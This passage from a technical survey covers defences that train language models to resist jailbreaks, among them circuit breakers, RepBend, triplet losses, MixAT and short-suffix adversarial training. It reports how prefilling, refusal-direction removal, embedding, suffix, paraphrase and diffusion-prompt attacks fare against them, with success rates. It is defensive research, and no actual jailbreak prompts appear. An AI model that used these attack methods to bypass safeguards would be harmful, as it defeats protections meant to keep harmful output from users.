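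Labunets fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The training refusals had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, and each run stopped once the model refused at least 60% of the questions. Models trained on more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when the refusal direction was removed. Groups of harmful requests with more varied refusals showed the same pattern in the unmodified model, but the requests also differed between groups.

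Labunets also measured the developers' successive releases of the model. The pretrained version hardly refused and had no working refusal direction. A working direction appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and removing it had a much larger effect in the later releases, although the direction had barely changed. The releases differ in too many ways to attribute the larger effect to any one training stage.

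This is a case study of one small model, and Labunets doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence. If the result holds for other models, CAT's single refusal sentence should concentrate refusal more than the varied refusals that Sheshadri and colleagues used. Yu and colleagues trained their CAT baseline on ReFAT's data, so their results do not test this prediction.

Labunets removed only one direction at a time, but an attacker could remove several. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models and found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Xie and colleagues tested two kinds of direction from this work on Llama 3. Against the original model, removing one kind succeeded on 90.6% of requests and removing the other on 46.8%. Neither attack succeeded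 on any request against DeepRefusal, although its training had removed only a single direction.

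## Circuit breakers: redirecting the activations behind harmful answers

CAT, LAT and ReFAT train a model to keep refusing while something interferes with its input or its activations. Circuit breakers instead train on the harmful answers themselves. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) introduced the method, which trains a low-rank adapter so that, when the model starts on a harmful answer, its activations no longer resemble the ones the original model would have used to write it. The model then typically produces nonsense. The main version is called representation rerouting (RR).

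### Why train on answers

An attacker can ask for the same harmful answer in many ways, and adversarial training may cover only the ways that resemble its training attacks, as happened with R2D2. The answers vary much less than the requests. In the detective-novel example, the attacker might use a gibberish suffix, a story about a grandmother or a perturbed embedding, but the reply still has to name the murderer. Zou and colleagues argue that the activations behind that reply don't depend on how the attacker obtained it. If so, a defender can disrupt those activations without examples of attacks or a compute-intensive search for new ones during training.

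They also point out that a language model writes its answer over many steps. An attacker has to change only one decision to fool an image classifier, but a jailbreak has to keep the model producing harmful text for the whole answer, so the defender has a chance to interrupt it at every token. For these reasons they present circuit breakers as an alternative to adversarial training, meant to remove the model's ability to complete the harmful output rather than its weaknesses to particular attacks.

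The argument depends on the same answer producing similar activations however it is phrased. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) took 159 HarmBench requests with harmful answers and altered both, either by capitalising letters at random or by translating them into five languages. They then measured how far the circuit-breaker adapter for Llama 3 8B moved the activations of the altered and unaltered texts. For the alteration that the adapter affected least, it moved the activations on average 0.49 times as far as it did for the unaltered text, by cosine distance. The adapter's effect carries over to unfamiliar versions of an answer, but it can be much weaker.

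### One training step

The trainer uses two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful text, and the retain set contains text that the adapter should leave alone. Two copies of the model run side by side, the frozen original and the same model with the adapter switched on. One step goes as follows:

1. The trainer draws a batch from each set and runs both through the two models, recording the activations at layers 10 and 20.

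2. On the harmful batch, it computes the rerouting loss, which is the cosine similarity between the original activation and the new one, clipped at zero:
$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h_{\text{orig}} \cdot h_{\text{new}}}{\|h_{\text{orig}}\|\,\|h_{\text{new}}\|}\right)$$

3. On the retain batch, it computes the distance between the two activations:
$$\mathcal{L}_r = \|h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{new}}\|_2$$

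4. The optimiser updates the adapter to lower a weighted sum of the two, in which the weights change with the step number $t$ out of $T$:
$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the original model's activation on a piece of harmful text were (5, 0). If the adapter has moved it to (4, 3), the cosine between the two is 20/25 = 0.8, so the loss is 0.8 and training keeps turning the activation away from the original. If the adapter has moved it to (−1, 4.9), the cosine is −0.2. The clipping function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the loss is zero and the text no longer affects the adapter. Without the clipping, training would keep turning the activation until it pointed the opposite way, although the method only needs a right angle.

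The rerouting loss depends only on the angle between the original and new activations, not their lengths. Zou and colleagues found that activations often became much longer after a circuit breaker tripped, although the loss doesn't reward this. The retain loss penalises any change to an ordinary activation. Moving one from (5, 0) to (4, 3), for example, would give a loss of about 3.2.

For Llama 3 8B, $\alpha$ is 10 and training lasts 150 steps. The weights on the two losses start near 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 and 5, so the adapter first learns to disrupt harmful text, then increasingly to restore ordinary behaviour. Mistral 7B uses the same schedule with an $\alpha$ of 5. Each run took 20 minutes on a single A100.

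Assogba and colleagues re-implemented the method in 2026 on a different set of models and needed 500 steps to reroute harmful activations effectively while preserving the rest.

### Layers 10 and 20

Both models have 32 layers, so the loss uses activations from about a third and two thirds of the way through. Zou and colleagues put adapters on all the linear layers from layer 0 to layer 20. Adapters in later layers would be pointless because they cannot affect those activations. The choice of the two layers seems to be empirical. Zou and colleagues selected their settings using ready-made attack prompts on HarmBench's validation requests.

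Plots of the trained Llama 3 model's activations show the adapter taking effect at the layers where the loss applies. When the team prefilled the opening of a set of harmful instructions, the activations stayed close to the original model's at layer 5 but diverged sharply from layer 10 onwards, before the model had generated any text. On Mistral, the same opening with one word disguised by hyphens triggered the circuit breaker after the model had started writing, rather than during the prefill. The team calls this a common pattern under attack.

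The paper does not state the adapters' rank. Assogba and colleagues used rank 16. Simko and colleagues used the same rank for their own method so that they could compare it directly with earlier ones. At that rank, the adapter for Llama 3 8B would have about 27.5 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model. Zou and colleagues chose an adapter over changing the weights directly because they found it more stable and better at preserving ordinary behaviour.

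### What goes into the two sets

Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, then discarded any whose wording overlapped too much with HarmBench's standard requests.

When a model that already refuses well, such as Llama 3, processes "Who is the murderer?" followed by the forbidden name, its activations may partly represent refusal. Rerouting them could then damage the model's ability to refuse and leave the harmful process intact. The training data therefore included harmful answers with the request removed, so that the text begins directly with "The murderer is". In an ablation, this cut the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5% while preserving capabilities.

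The retain set contains UltraChat conversations and XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama 3 it also contains refusals of harmful requests, which help preserve the model's existing tendency to refuse them. Leaving these refusals out lowered the average attack success rate further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable.

One experiment tested how far the protection spreads by training a separate Llama 3 adapter on each of six categories of harmful data and evaluating every adapter on all six. Each adapter protected best in its own category. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected the other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. On Mistral, the choice of training category mattered less.

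The protection also depends on the form of the conversations used in training. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5 7B with circuit breakers and attacked it with ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns. The attack succeeded 76% of the time against the original model and 63% after training on single-turn harmful examples. Adding harmful multi-turn dialogues to the training data lowered the success rate to 15.5%. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations. In principle the method needs no examples of attacks, but in practice the harmful answers used in training have to resemble those an attacker will obtain.

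### Losses that failed

The rerouting loss was one of several candidates. RMU, an earlier method for making models forget dangerous knowledge, pushes activations towards one fixed random vector. Zou and colleagues tested RMU's loss and two others that draw a new random vector at each step. The table gives the average success rate of six attacks, in percent, with MT-Bench scores in brackets where they are clear.

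| Loss | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed random vector (RMU) | did not converge | 2.8 (7.1) |
| New random vector centred on zero | did not converge | not tested |
| New random vector with positive entries | 9.7 (8.0) | 6.1 |
| Clipped cosine (RR) | 2.5 (8.0) | 7.0 (7.5) |

The cosine loss was clearly best on Llama 3. On Mistral it gave the least robust model of the three, but the team preferred it because the random vectors reduced capability. They don't explain why training worked with random vectors that had positive entries but failed with centred ones.

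### The 2024 results

The main results cover ten kinds of test on HarmBench requests. HarmBench's classifier judged the replies, and the team checked its verdicts by hand. In the table, "translated" requests are in six languages other than English, and "steering" adds a vector to the activations to make the model less likely to refuse. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral with RR | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 with RR |
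|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP, transferred | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translated | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
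| Input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Steering | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate by about 90% on Llama 3 and 87% on Mistral, with hardly any change in MT-Bench scores, which was remarkable at the time. R2D2 was slightly better than Mistral with circuit breakers at resisting GCG and translated requests, but did worse on everything else, often by a wide margin. The comparison somewhat favours circuit breakers, because R2D2 started from a base model without chat training.

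Two thirds of Llama 3's original average comes from prefilling, embedding attacks and steering, which all bypass the model's refusals without clever wording. Across the other seven rows, the average fell from 17.8% to 2.4%. The team also ran the attacks itself, with its own settings. Simko and colleagues later ran stronger embedding attacks, described below, and got much higher success rates. The steering test probably understates the risk too, because its steering vectors came from the hardened model itself. In Xie and colleagues' removal tests, that choice hid most of a circuit-breaker model's weakness.

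Zou and colleagues extended the method to images and to software agents. They trained adapters on layers 14 to 16 of the language part of LLaVA-NeXT, a model that accepts images, and applied the loss at layer 16. They then used projected gradient descent to alter the pixels of images to get harmful answers. This attack succeeded on 91.0% of 133 requests before training and 14.3% afterwards. A prompt telling the model to refuse unsafe requests didn't help, as the attack still succeeded on 96.2% of requests.

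The test on agents used 100 newly written requests to do something harmful with a tool, such as sending a fraudulent email. When the attacker forced the reply to start with the name of the tool, Llama 3 complied 82% of the time without circuit breakers and 14% with them. Its score on an ordinary tool-use benchmark was slightly higher with circuit breakers.

### Reading activations without changing them

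If harmful answers have recognisable activations, a defender could watch for them and leave the model unchanged. Zou and colleagues trained two classifiers, called probes, on the same data. One was linear and the other was a small neural network with two hidden layers. Each probe checks every token of the reply, and if it flags any as harmful, the system stops and sends a refusal. The researchers set the threshold so that the system refused about as many ordinary requests as the circuit-breaker model did.

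Across five kinds of test, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 32.6% of the time with no defence, 9.0% with the linear probe, 6.8% with the neural probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. On Mistral, the gap between the neural probe (14.3%) and circuit breakers (11.2%) was smaller, and the neural probe did better against human-written jailbreaks and embedding attacks.

The probe faced an easier test because the attacker didn't know about it. Like LATPC's correction, the probe is separate from the weights, so users of an open-weight model could leave it out. This isn't a problem for a company that serves its model through an API. The two defences can also be combined, and a probe could detect the unusual activations that a tripped circuit breaker produces.

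### Cygnet

Several of the researchers worked at Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security, and the paper also reports results for the company's model, Cygnet. Cygnet is a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. It gave no harmful answers in nine of the ten tests, and the embedding attack succeeded 7.9% of the time, so the average across the ten was 0.8%. That is a reduction by a factor of about 48, although the paper describes it as roughly two orders of magnitude. Cygnet also scored higher than Llama 3 on MT-Bench (8.21 against 8.05) and on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests (71.9 against 68.8).

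The paper does not show how much of this comes from circuit breakers, because it does not specify the other methods or test them one at a time. Gray Swan's *Cygnet v1.0.0* attributes the model to the company's latest research in "control and robust alignment". Gray Swan's *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet* offers it through a free chat interface, a paid API and on-premises contracts, but says that no existing model can guarantee absolute safety. Cygnet is best seen as a product demonstration from 2024, and the evidence for the training method is in the RR columns of the table.

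### Later versions of the loss

#### RepBend

Clipping the cosine at zero means that training stops once the new activation is at a right angle to the old one. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, wanted to push harmful activations further away and also give them somewhere to go. Their method, RepBend, trains a rank-16 adapter with this loss:

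$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\|_2 - \alpha\|v_u\|_2 - \beta\,\mathrm{cos\_sim}(A_u) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here $v_s$ is the change the adapter makes to activations on safe text, and $v_u$ is the change on unsafe text. The first term keeps $v_s$ small and the second makes $v_u$ large. The third rewards the model for giving all unsafe requests similar activations, so that it refuses consistently instead of producing random text. The KL term is the same penalty on safe text that LAT uses for Llama 3.

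Across eight attacks, the average success rate against RepBend models was 3.1% for Llama 3 8B and 3.3% for Mistral 7B. Against the released circuit-breaker models, it was 8.0% and 11.7%. When Yousefpour and colleagues retrained circuit breakers in their own setup, the rates were 8.6% and 19.2%.

RepBend's harmful training data includes jailbreak prompts written by people and models, while the original circuit-breaker set contains plain harmful requests and answers, so some of the improvement may come from the data. The second term also has no lower limit, much like the away term that came to dominate early CAT runs. Simko and colleagues report that RepBend needs careful stopping rules for this reason, and they measured a large loss of mathematical ability in the released Llama 3 version.

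#### The triplet loss

Simko and colleagues built a more general loss from an idea in face recognition, where a network learns to place two photographs of one person closer together than photographs of different people. Write $h$ for the original activation on a harmful text, $h'$ for the new one, and $\bar{h}'$ for the average of the new harmful activations in the batch. The harmful part of their loss is

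$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(h', \bar{h}') - d(h', h) + m\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance and $m$ is a margin. It reaches zero once the new activation is closer to the harmful average than to its own old position, by at least $m$. A matching term for harmless text keeps those activations near their old positions and away from the harmful average, and a KL term protects ordinary answers.

The rerouting loss in circuit breakers is a special case of this loss, with the first distance set to zero, the second set to the cosine distance $1 - \cos(h', h)$, and the margin set to 1. Substituting these values gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 - (1 - \cos(h', h)) + 1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(h', h))$.

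The team also tried a version in which an attacker inserts a small trained module at a random layer to push the model towards harmful answers. The attacked activations make up 30% of the harmful examples. This version adds adversarial training to circuit breakers, a method its inventors had offered as a replacement for adversarial training. Training takes up to 12 hours on an H200, a newer and faster processor than the A100.

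The table gives success rates in percent on Llama 3 8B. REINFORCE-GCG is a version of GCG that optimises for harmful replies in general instead of a fixed opening. The embedding attack used six configurations on each of 41 requests and kept the most harmful result.

| Defence | REINFORCE-GCG (HarmBench judge) | Embeddings (HarmBench judge) | Embeddings (StrongREJECT judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 100 | 90.2 |
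| Circuit breakers | 13.8 | 90.2 | 29.3 |
| RepBend | 11.3 | 73.2 | 39.0 |
| Triplet | 0.0 | 65.9 | 12.2 |
| Triplet with attacker | 3.8 | 75.6 | 4.9 |

The two judges score the same replies very differently. Simko and colleagues found that HarmBench's judge tends to score a reply on its first few tokens, even if the rest is nonsense. A circuit-breaker model under attack often produces a compliant opening followed by gibberish, so its measured robustness depends much more on the choice of judge than that of a model that refuses cleanly.

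The triplet loss did better than circuit breakers on Llama 3 under both judges. Some of the differences amount to only a few replies, since 12.2% of 41 requests is five replies and 4.9% is two. On Mistral, the triplet loss did better under the StrongREJECT judge (34.2% against 41.5%) but worse under HarmBench's judge (97.6% against 85.4%).

#### Separating harmless requests that sound dangerous

Lu and colleagues kept the rerouting loss and added a second loss that pushes the activations of the model's refusals toward a right angle with its original activations on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. They argue that without the second loss, the adapter disrupts the activations on these requests along with those on harmful ones. On Llama 3 8B, ActorAttack succeeded 16.5% of the time against both their model and a circuit-breaker model, but theirs refused harmless requests about 20 percentage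 points less often.

Lu and colleagues also found that circuit breakers barely worked on two models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, plain harmful requests succeeded 55.4% of the time before circuit-breaker training and 52.8% after it. With their own method, the rate was 13.3%. They suspect that reasoning models represent harmful content differently.

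#### Repulsion from another model

*AnchorRep* (2026) pushes activations away from those of a second model, so that attacks optimised on one model transfer less easily to another. At layer 16, its loss uses centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. On Llama 3 8B, with Phi-3 as the second model, attack success rates were at most 2% with rank-32 adapters on every layer, and between 12% and 44% when the adapters covered only some layers.

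The total capacity of the adapter seems to matter more than its position. Raising the rank of adapters on a band of middle layers, until they had as many parameters as the full set, restored the defence even though the early layers stayed frozen. This result weakens the proposed explanation that frozen early layers keep passing on activations that adversarial suffixes can exploit.

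## Stronger training attacks: rewritten prompts, short suffixes and reweighted examples

CAT slightly perturbs the embeddings of harmful requests during training but leaves their wording unchanged. Rewriting a request moves it much further from the original, and *MIXAT* found that many hardened models fail on rewritten requests. The released CAT version of Zephyr 7B complied with 2.5% of plain harmful requests and 5% of those with a GCG suffix, but with 40% when PAP rephrased the request and 42.5% when PAIR or TAP rewrote it.

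### Counting a request as broken

Papers usually report one success rate per attack, which invites the reader to average them. For the Llama 3 8B model that the MixAT team hardened with CAT, the average over seven kinds of test is 23%. But an attacker can try all seven and needs only one to work. That is what the "at least one" rate, ALO-ASR, counts. For $N$ requests and a set of attacks $A$,

$$\text{ALO-ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\max_{a \in A}\; c\big(f(x_i^{(a)}),\, y_i\big)$$

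where $x_i^{(a)}$ is the prompt that attack $a$ produces for request $i$, and $c$ is the judge. For the same Llama 3 model, ALO-ASR is 82.5%.

The combined success rate is at least that of the best single attack, which here was PAIR at 70%. It is higher when other attacks break requests that the best one doesn't. On one Zephyr model hardened with LAT, no single attack succeeded more than 30% of the time, but together they broke 52.5% of the requests.

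ALO-ASR is only comparable between models that faced the same attacks and the same judge. Adding an attack can only raise it, as can harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags. It can also understate the success of an attacker who asks again. MixAT sampled ten replies per prompt from a hardened Llama 3 model at several temperatures, which control how random the replies are. The average success rate hardly changed, but the chance that at least one of the ten replies was harmful rose with temperature.

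### How MixAT trains

MixAT keeps CAT's loss, its single refusal sentence and its adapter on a 4-bit model. It changes where the embedding attack starts. For each batch of harmful requests, training goes as follows:

1. The trainer flips a coin that comes up heads with probability $\alpha = 0.5$.

2. On heads, it swaps each request for a paraphrase that another language model has written with one of PAP's 40 persuasion strategies, picked at random. "Who is the murderer?" might become "My book club meets tonight and I never finished the last chapter. Could you help me keep up?" On tails, the plain request stays.

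3. The trainer runs an ordinary CAT step on the resulting text, perturbing its embeddings inside a radius of 0.075 and then updating the adapter.

In step 2, heads gives the attacker the set

$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ contains the paraphrases of $x$. CAT searches one small ball around the original request, whereas MixAT searches a small ball around each of many paraphrases. PAP suits this because it is cheap. Writing the paraphrases cost less than a dollar per training run.

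The team argues that a perturbed paraphrase covers more of the space that attackers use. To support this, they measured the similarity between attack prompts and found that the perturbed paraphrase was the furthest from the original request and closer to the GCG prompts. But they compared six versions of a single request, so the result is more an illustration than a test.

Three variants show which parts of the method matter. One trains only on unperturbed paraphrases. DualAT trains on either unperturbed paraphrases or perturbed plain requests in each batch. The static version of MixAT computes all its attacks against the original model instead of the current one. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, in percent.

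| Training | Plain request | Human-written | GCG | AutoDAN | PAP | PAIR | TAP | ALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 82.5 | 47.5 | 22.5 | 45.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 |
| CAT, retrained | 0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 0 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 47.5 | 82.5 |
| LAT, released model | 2.5 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| LAT, retrained | 2.5 | 52.5 | 17.5 | 0 | 30.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 67.5 |
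| Paraphrases only | 22.5 | 40.0 | 52.5 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 15.0 | 70.0 |
| DualAT | 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| MixAT, static | 12.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 30.0 | 22.5 | 55.0 |
| MixAT | 0 | 0 | 22.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

The model trained only on paraphrases learned to refuse persuasive requests but little else. Compared with the unprotected model, it complied with plain harmful requests almost as often, and GCG succeeded against it slightly more often. DualAT fixed most of these failures, and MixAT did better still.

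The difference between DualAT and MixAT on Llama 3 is only five requests out of 40, but a sweep on Zephyr supports it. Ten MixAT models trained with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1 had an ALO-ASR of 5% to 22.5%, while DualAT ranged from 15% to 72.5% for values between 0.1 and 0.9. When only a tenth of the batches used paraphrases, MixAT scored 22.5% and DualAT 47.5%. The sweep does not identify a best value of $\alpha$. MixAT scored 15% at the default of 0.5 and 5% at 0.6.

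MixAT is still weakest against GCG, which broke at least nine of the ten requests that any attack broke on Llama 3. The team therefore tried a training mixture in which 10% of the attacks start from GCG suffixes, 45% from paraphrases and 45% from plain requests, all with added embedding perturbations. To save compute, they ran GCG for 100 steps in training, compared with 500 in testing. The new mixture cut GCG's success rate to 2.5%.

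#### The LAT and CAT baselines

The released LAT model is the closest competitor to MixAT. GCG never succeeded against it, and its ALO-ASR was 40%, but the figure was 67.5% when the MixAT team retrained LAT with the public code. No released LAT model existed for Zephyr, so the team trained its own. A run with the KL penalty had an ALO-ASR of 97.5%, and one that used ordinary fine-tuning as its utility term reached 52.5% but lost more than half its MMLU score. Assogba and colleagues had similar trouble with LAT, so the retrained figures probably reflect the difficulty of tuning it as much as the method's limits. The fairest comparison on Llama 3 is therefore 25% for MixAT against 40% for the released LAT model.

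CAT was easier to reproduce. On Zephyr, the retrained version had an ALO-ASR of 67.5% and the released one 70%.

#### Other models

The team also trained two larger Qwen models and two more small ones. The table gives ALO-ASR in percent, and the team retrained all the CAT and LAT models in it.

| Model | None | CAT | LAT | Paraphrases only | MixAT | MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100 | 67.5 | 97.5 | 77.5 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
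| Mistral 7B | 100 | 95.0 | – | 100 | 52.5 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 70.0 | 25.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 82.5 | – | 67.5 | 12.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 92.5 | 75.0 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 | 82.5 | – | 100 | 7.5 | – |

The MixAT abstract reports an ALO-ASR below 20%. That holds for four of the six models but not for Llama 3 or Mistral. On Mistral, GCG still succeeded 40% of the time and PAIR 25%. The result on the 32-billion-parameter model is encouraging because nearly all the other evidence on hardening comes from models of two to eight billion parameters. CAT made that model much more resistant to GCG and human-written jailbreaks, but PAIR still broke it on 65% of requests, compared with 2.5% after MixAT training.

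MixAT also resisted two attacks outside the main set. BEAST, a fast suffix search, never succeeded against the Zephyr or Llama 3 model trained with MixAT. I-FSJ, which fills the prompt with examples of compliant answers, succeeded 8% of the time against Llama 3 trained with MixAT, compared with 94% for the undefended model and 0% for the CAT and LAT versions. MixAT's helpfulness scores were mixed, but its adapter can be scaled up or down after training to trade off robustness and helpfulness.

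### What 40 requests can show

All these percentages come from the first 40 requests in the HarmBench test set that don't concern copyright, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. If attacks succeed on ten of the 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%, so the gap between MixAT and the released LAT model on Llama 3 could be due to chance.

The attacks are also random. The team ran five attacks three times against the same released CAT model and got ALO-ASRs of 70%, 40% and 55%. PAIR alone scored 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. MixAT's results varied much less, at 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%, and three training runs with different random seeds all gave 12.5%. Randomness matters most for moderately robust models, where chance decides whether many attacks succeed. A single PAIR figure for a CAT model is therefore very unreliable, and this applies to some of the figures in the tables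 above.

The larger test is more convincing. At least one attack succeeded on 56.2% of the 240 HarmBench requests against the Zephyr model trained with CAT, and on 6.7% against the one trained with MixAT. The team left GCG out of this test because running it on all 240 requests would have taken six days on an A100 for each model.

Numerical precision also affects attack success. The standard set-up stores the model at 4 bits in both training and testing. When the team trained and tested at higher precision, ALO-ASR rose from 67.5% to 90% for CAT on Zephyr and from 15% to 22.5% for MixAT.

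### Training costs

The team estimated the cost of each training run in US dollars. Where the table gives two figures, the lower is for one H200 and the higher is for several A100s.

| Model | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | MixAT | MixAT with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 192.0 | 20.0 | 8.3 | 10.6–11.2 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | – | 32.3 | 7.1 | 8.3–21.9 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | – | 56.7 | 11.3 | 30.2 | 242.7 |
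| Qwen2.5 32B | – | 113.3 | – | 52.7 | – |

MixAT used less compute than CAT only because it trained for 300 steps instead of 760. On the same two A100s, a step took about 48 seconds with MixAT and 32 with CAT. Shortening CAT to MixAT's schedule did little harm, raising its ALO-ASR on Zephyr from 67.5% to 75%, so CAT could have used less compute than MixAT. Adding GCG suffixes multiplies MixAT's compute by about eight.

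### Prompts worked out from the answer

PAP's 40 strategies are only one family of rewordings. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested hardened models with prompts from a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes only from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can start with a harmful answer and write a request that would naturally come before it. Given the answer "The murderer is the gardener", for example, it might produce a reading-comprehension question.

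These prompts broke the Llama 3 model trained with MixAT and GCG on 77% of 100 requests, while GCG, PAIR and two other attacks each succeeded on 4% or less. The prompts also broke the models trained with CAT on 88% of requests, with LAT on 94% and with circuit breakers on 92%.

The team then trained on such prompts. Distributional adversarial training (DAT) samples 1,000 prompts for each harmful answer, keeps the 16 that work best against the model and runs CAT on them. On Llama 3, this cut the diffusion attack's success rate to 32% and the share of requests that any attack broke to 36%. On Qwen2.5 14B, that share was 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT with GCG. But DAT trains on the same kind of prompts that the diffusion attack uses, so this isn't a held-out attack for DAT. GCG and PAIR each had an 8% success rate against DAT on Llama 3, similar to their 4% and 13% against CAT.

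As with paraphrases, training on the new prompts was not enough without embedding attacks. Against a model trained only on the diffusion prompts, the diffusion attack had a 23% success rate, but a much cruder attack, which keeps resubmitting randomly altered versions of the request, succeeded on 88% of requests.

### Training on short suffixes

GCG suffixes add a lot of compute to training, but in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues argue that the suffixes used in training can be much shorter than the ones an attacker will use.

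The theory uses the same kind of small regression model as the analysis of CAT by Fu and Wang, with $N$ examples in each prompt. Here the attacker appends extra examples to the prompt and shifts each one by up to a fixed distance. Suppose training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ extra examples and the later attack uses $M_{\text{test}}$. If each example has $d$ coordinates, the trained model's squared error under attack is at most

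$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}\right) + \mathcal{O}\!\left(d + \frac{d^2}{N}\right)$$

Only the first term depends on the suffixes, and it is proportional to the fourth power of $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. If the attacker quadruples the suffix from 20 to 80 tokens, doubling the training suffix, say from 10 to 20, keeps the term unchanged. The training suffix therefore needs to grow only like $\sqrt{M}$ to protect against a suffix of length $M$.

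The theorem describes growth rates and gives no constants, so a developer can't conclude from it that training on ten-token suffixes will stop hundred-token attacks. It also assumes that the suffix is not much longer than the prompt and that the attacker can shift each example by about its own length. Like the theorem about CAT, it is an upper bound, proved for a model trained on an approximation of the real objective.

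Fu, Ding and colleagues tested the idea on five chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained adapters on the query and key matrices against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. GCG's success rate correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes cut success rates by at least 30% in every setting, even against suffixes of 120 tokens.

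This supports the practical advice better than it supports the square root. Longer attacks succeed more often and longer training suffixes protect more, so the success rate would also correlate with the plain ratio $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$. The pattern also weakens for attacks the model didn't train on. With BEAST and with GCQ, another suffix search, the correlation was significant on only some of the models and absent on Llama 3. Two other suffix attacks rarely succeeded against the trained models, so there was little variation in their success rates for the ratio to explain.

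Shorter suffixes save a modest amount of training time. On Vicuna 7B, training took 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes, 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 10.2 hours with five-token suffixes.

Training on longer suffixes didn't help against rewritten prompts. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% to 42% with 20-token suffixes and was 55% with 50-token ones. The success rate of DeepInception, the fixed role-play prompt, fell from 76% to zero. In Fu and Wang's later experiments on Vicuna with the same 100 requests, about 16 minutes of CAT cut PAIR's success rate from 64.4% to 7.8% but also halved the model's helpfulness score. The two studies ran PAIR under different conditions, but there is little sign that training on real suffixes protects a model against rewritten prompts better than training on perturbed embeddings does.

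### WARDEN: more weight on hard examples

Zhang and colleagues left the training attack alone and changed how the trainer combines the losses. CAT averages the adversarial loss over the harmful requests in a batch. If the model safely refuses seven of them and is about to comply with the eighth, the average still looks good. WARDEN, published in May 2026, replaces the average with

$$\lambda\,\varepsilon_{\text{KL}} + (\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\exp\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)$$

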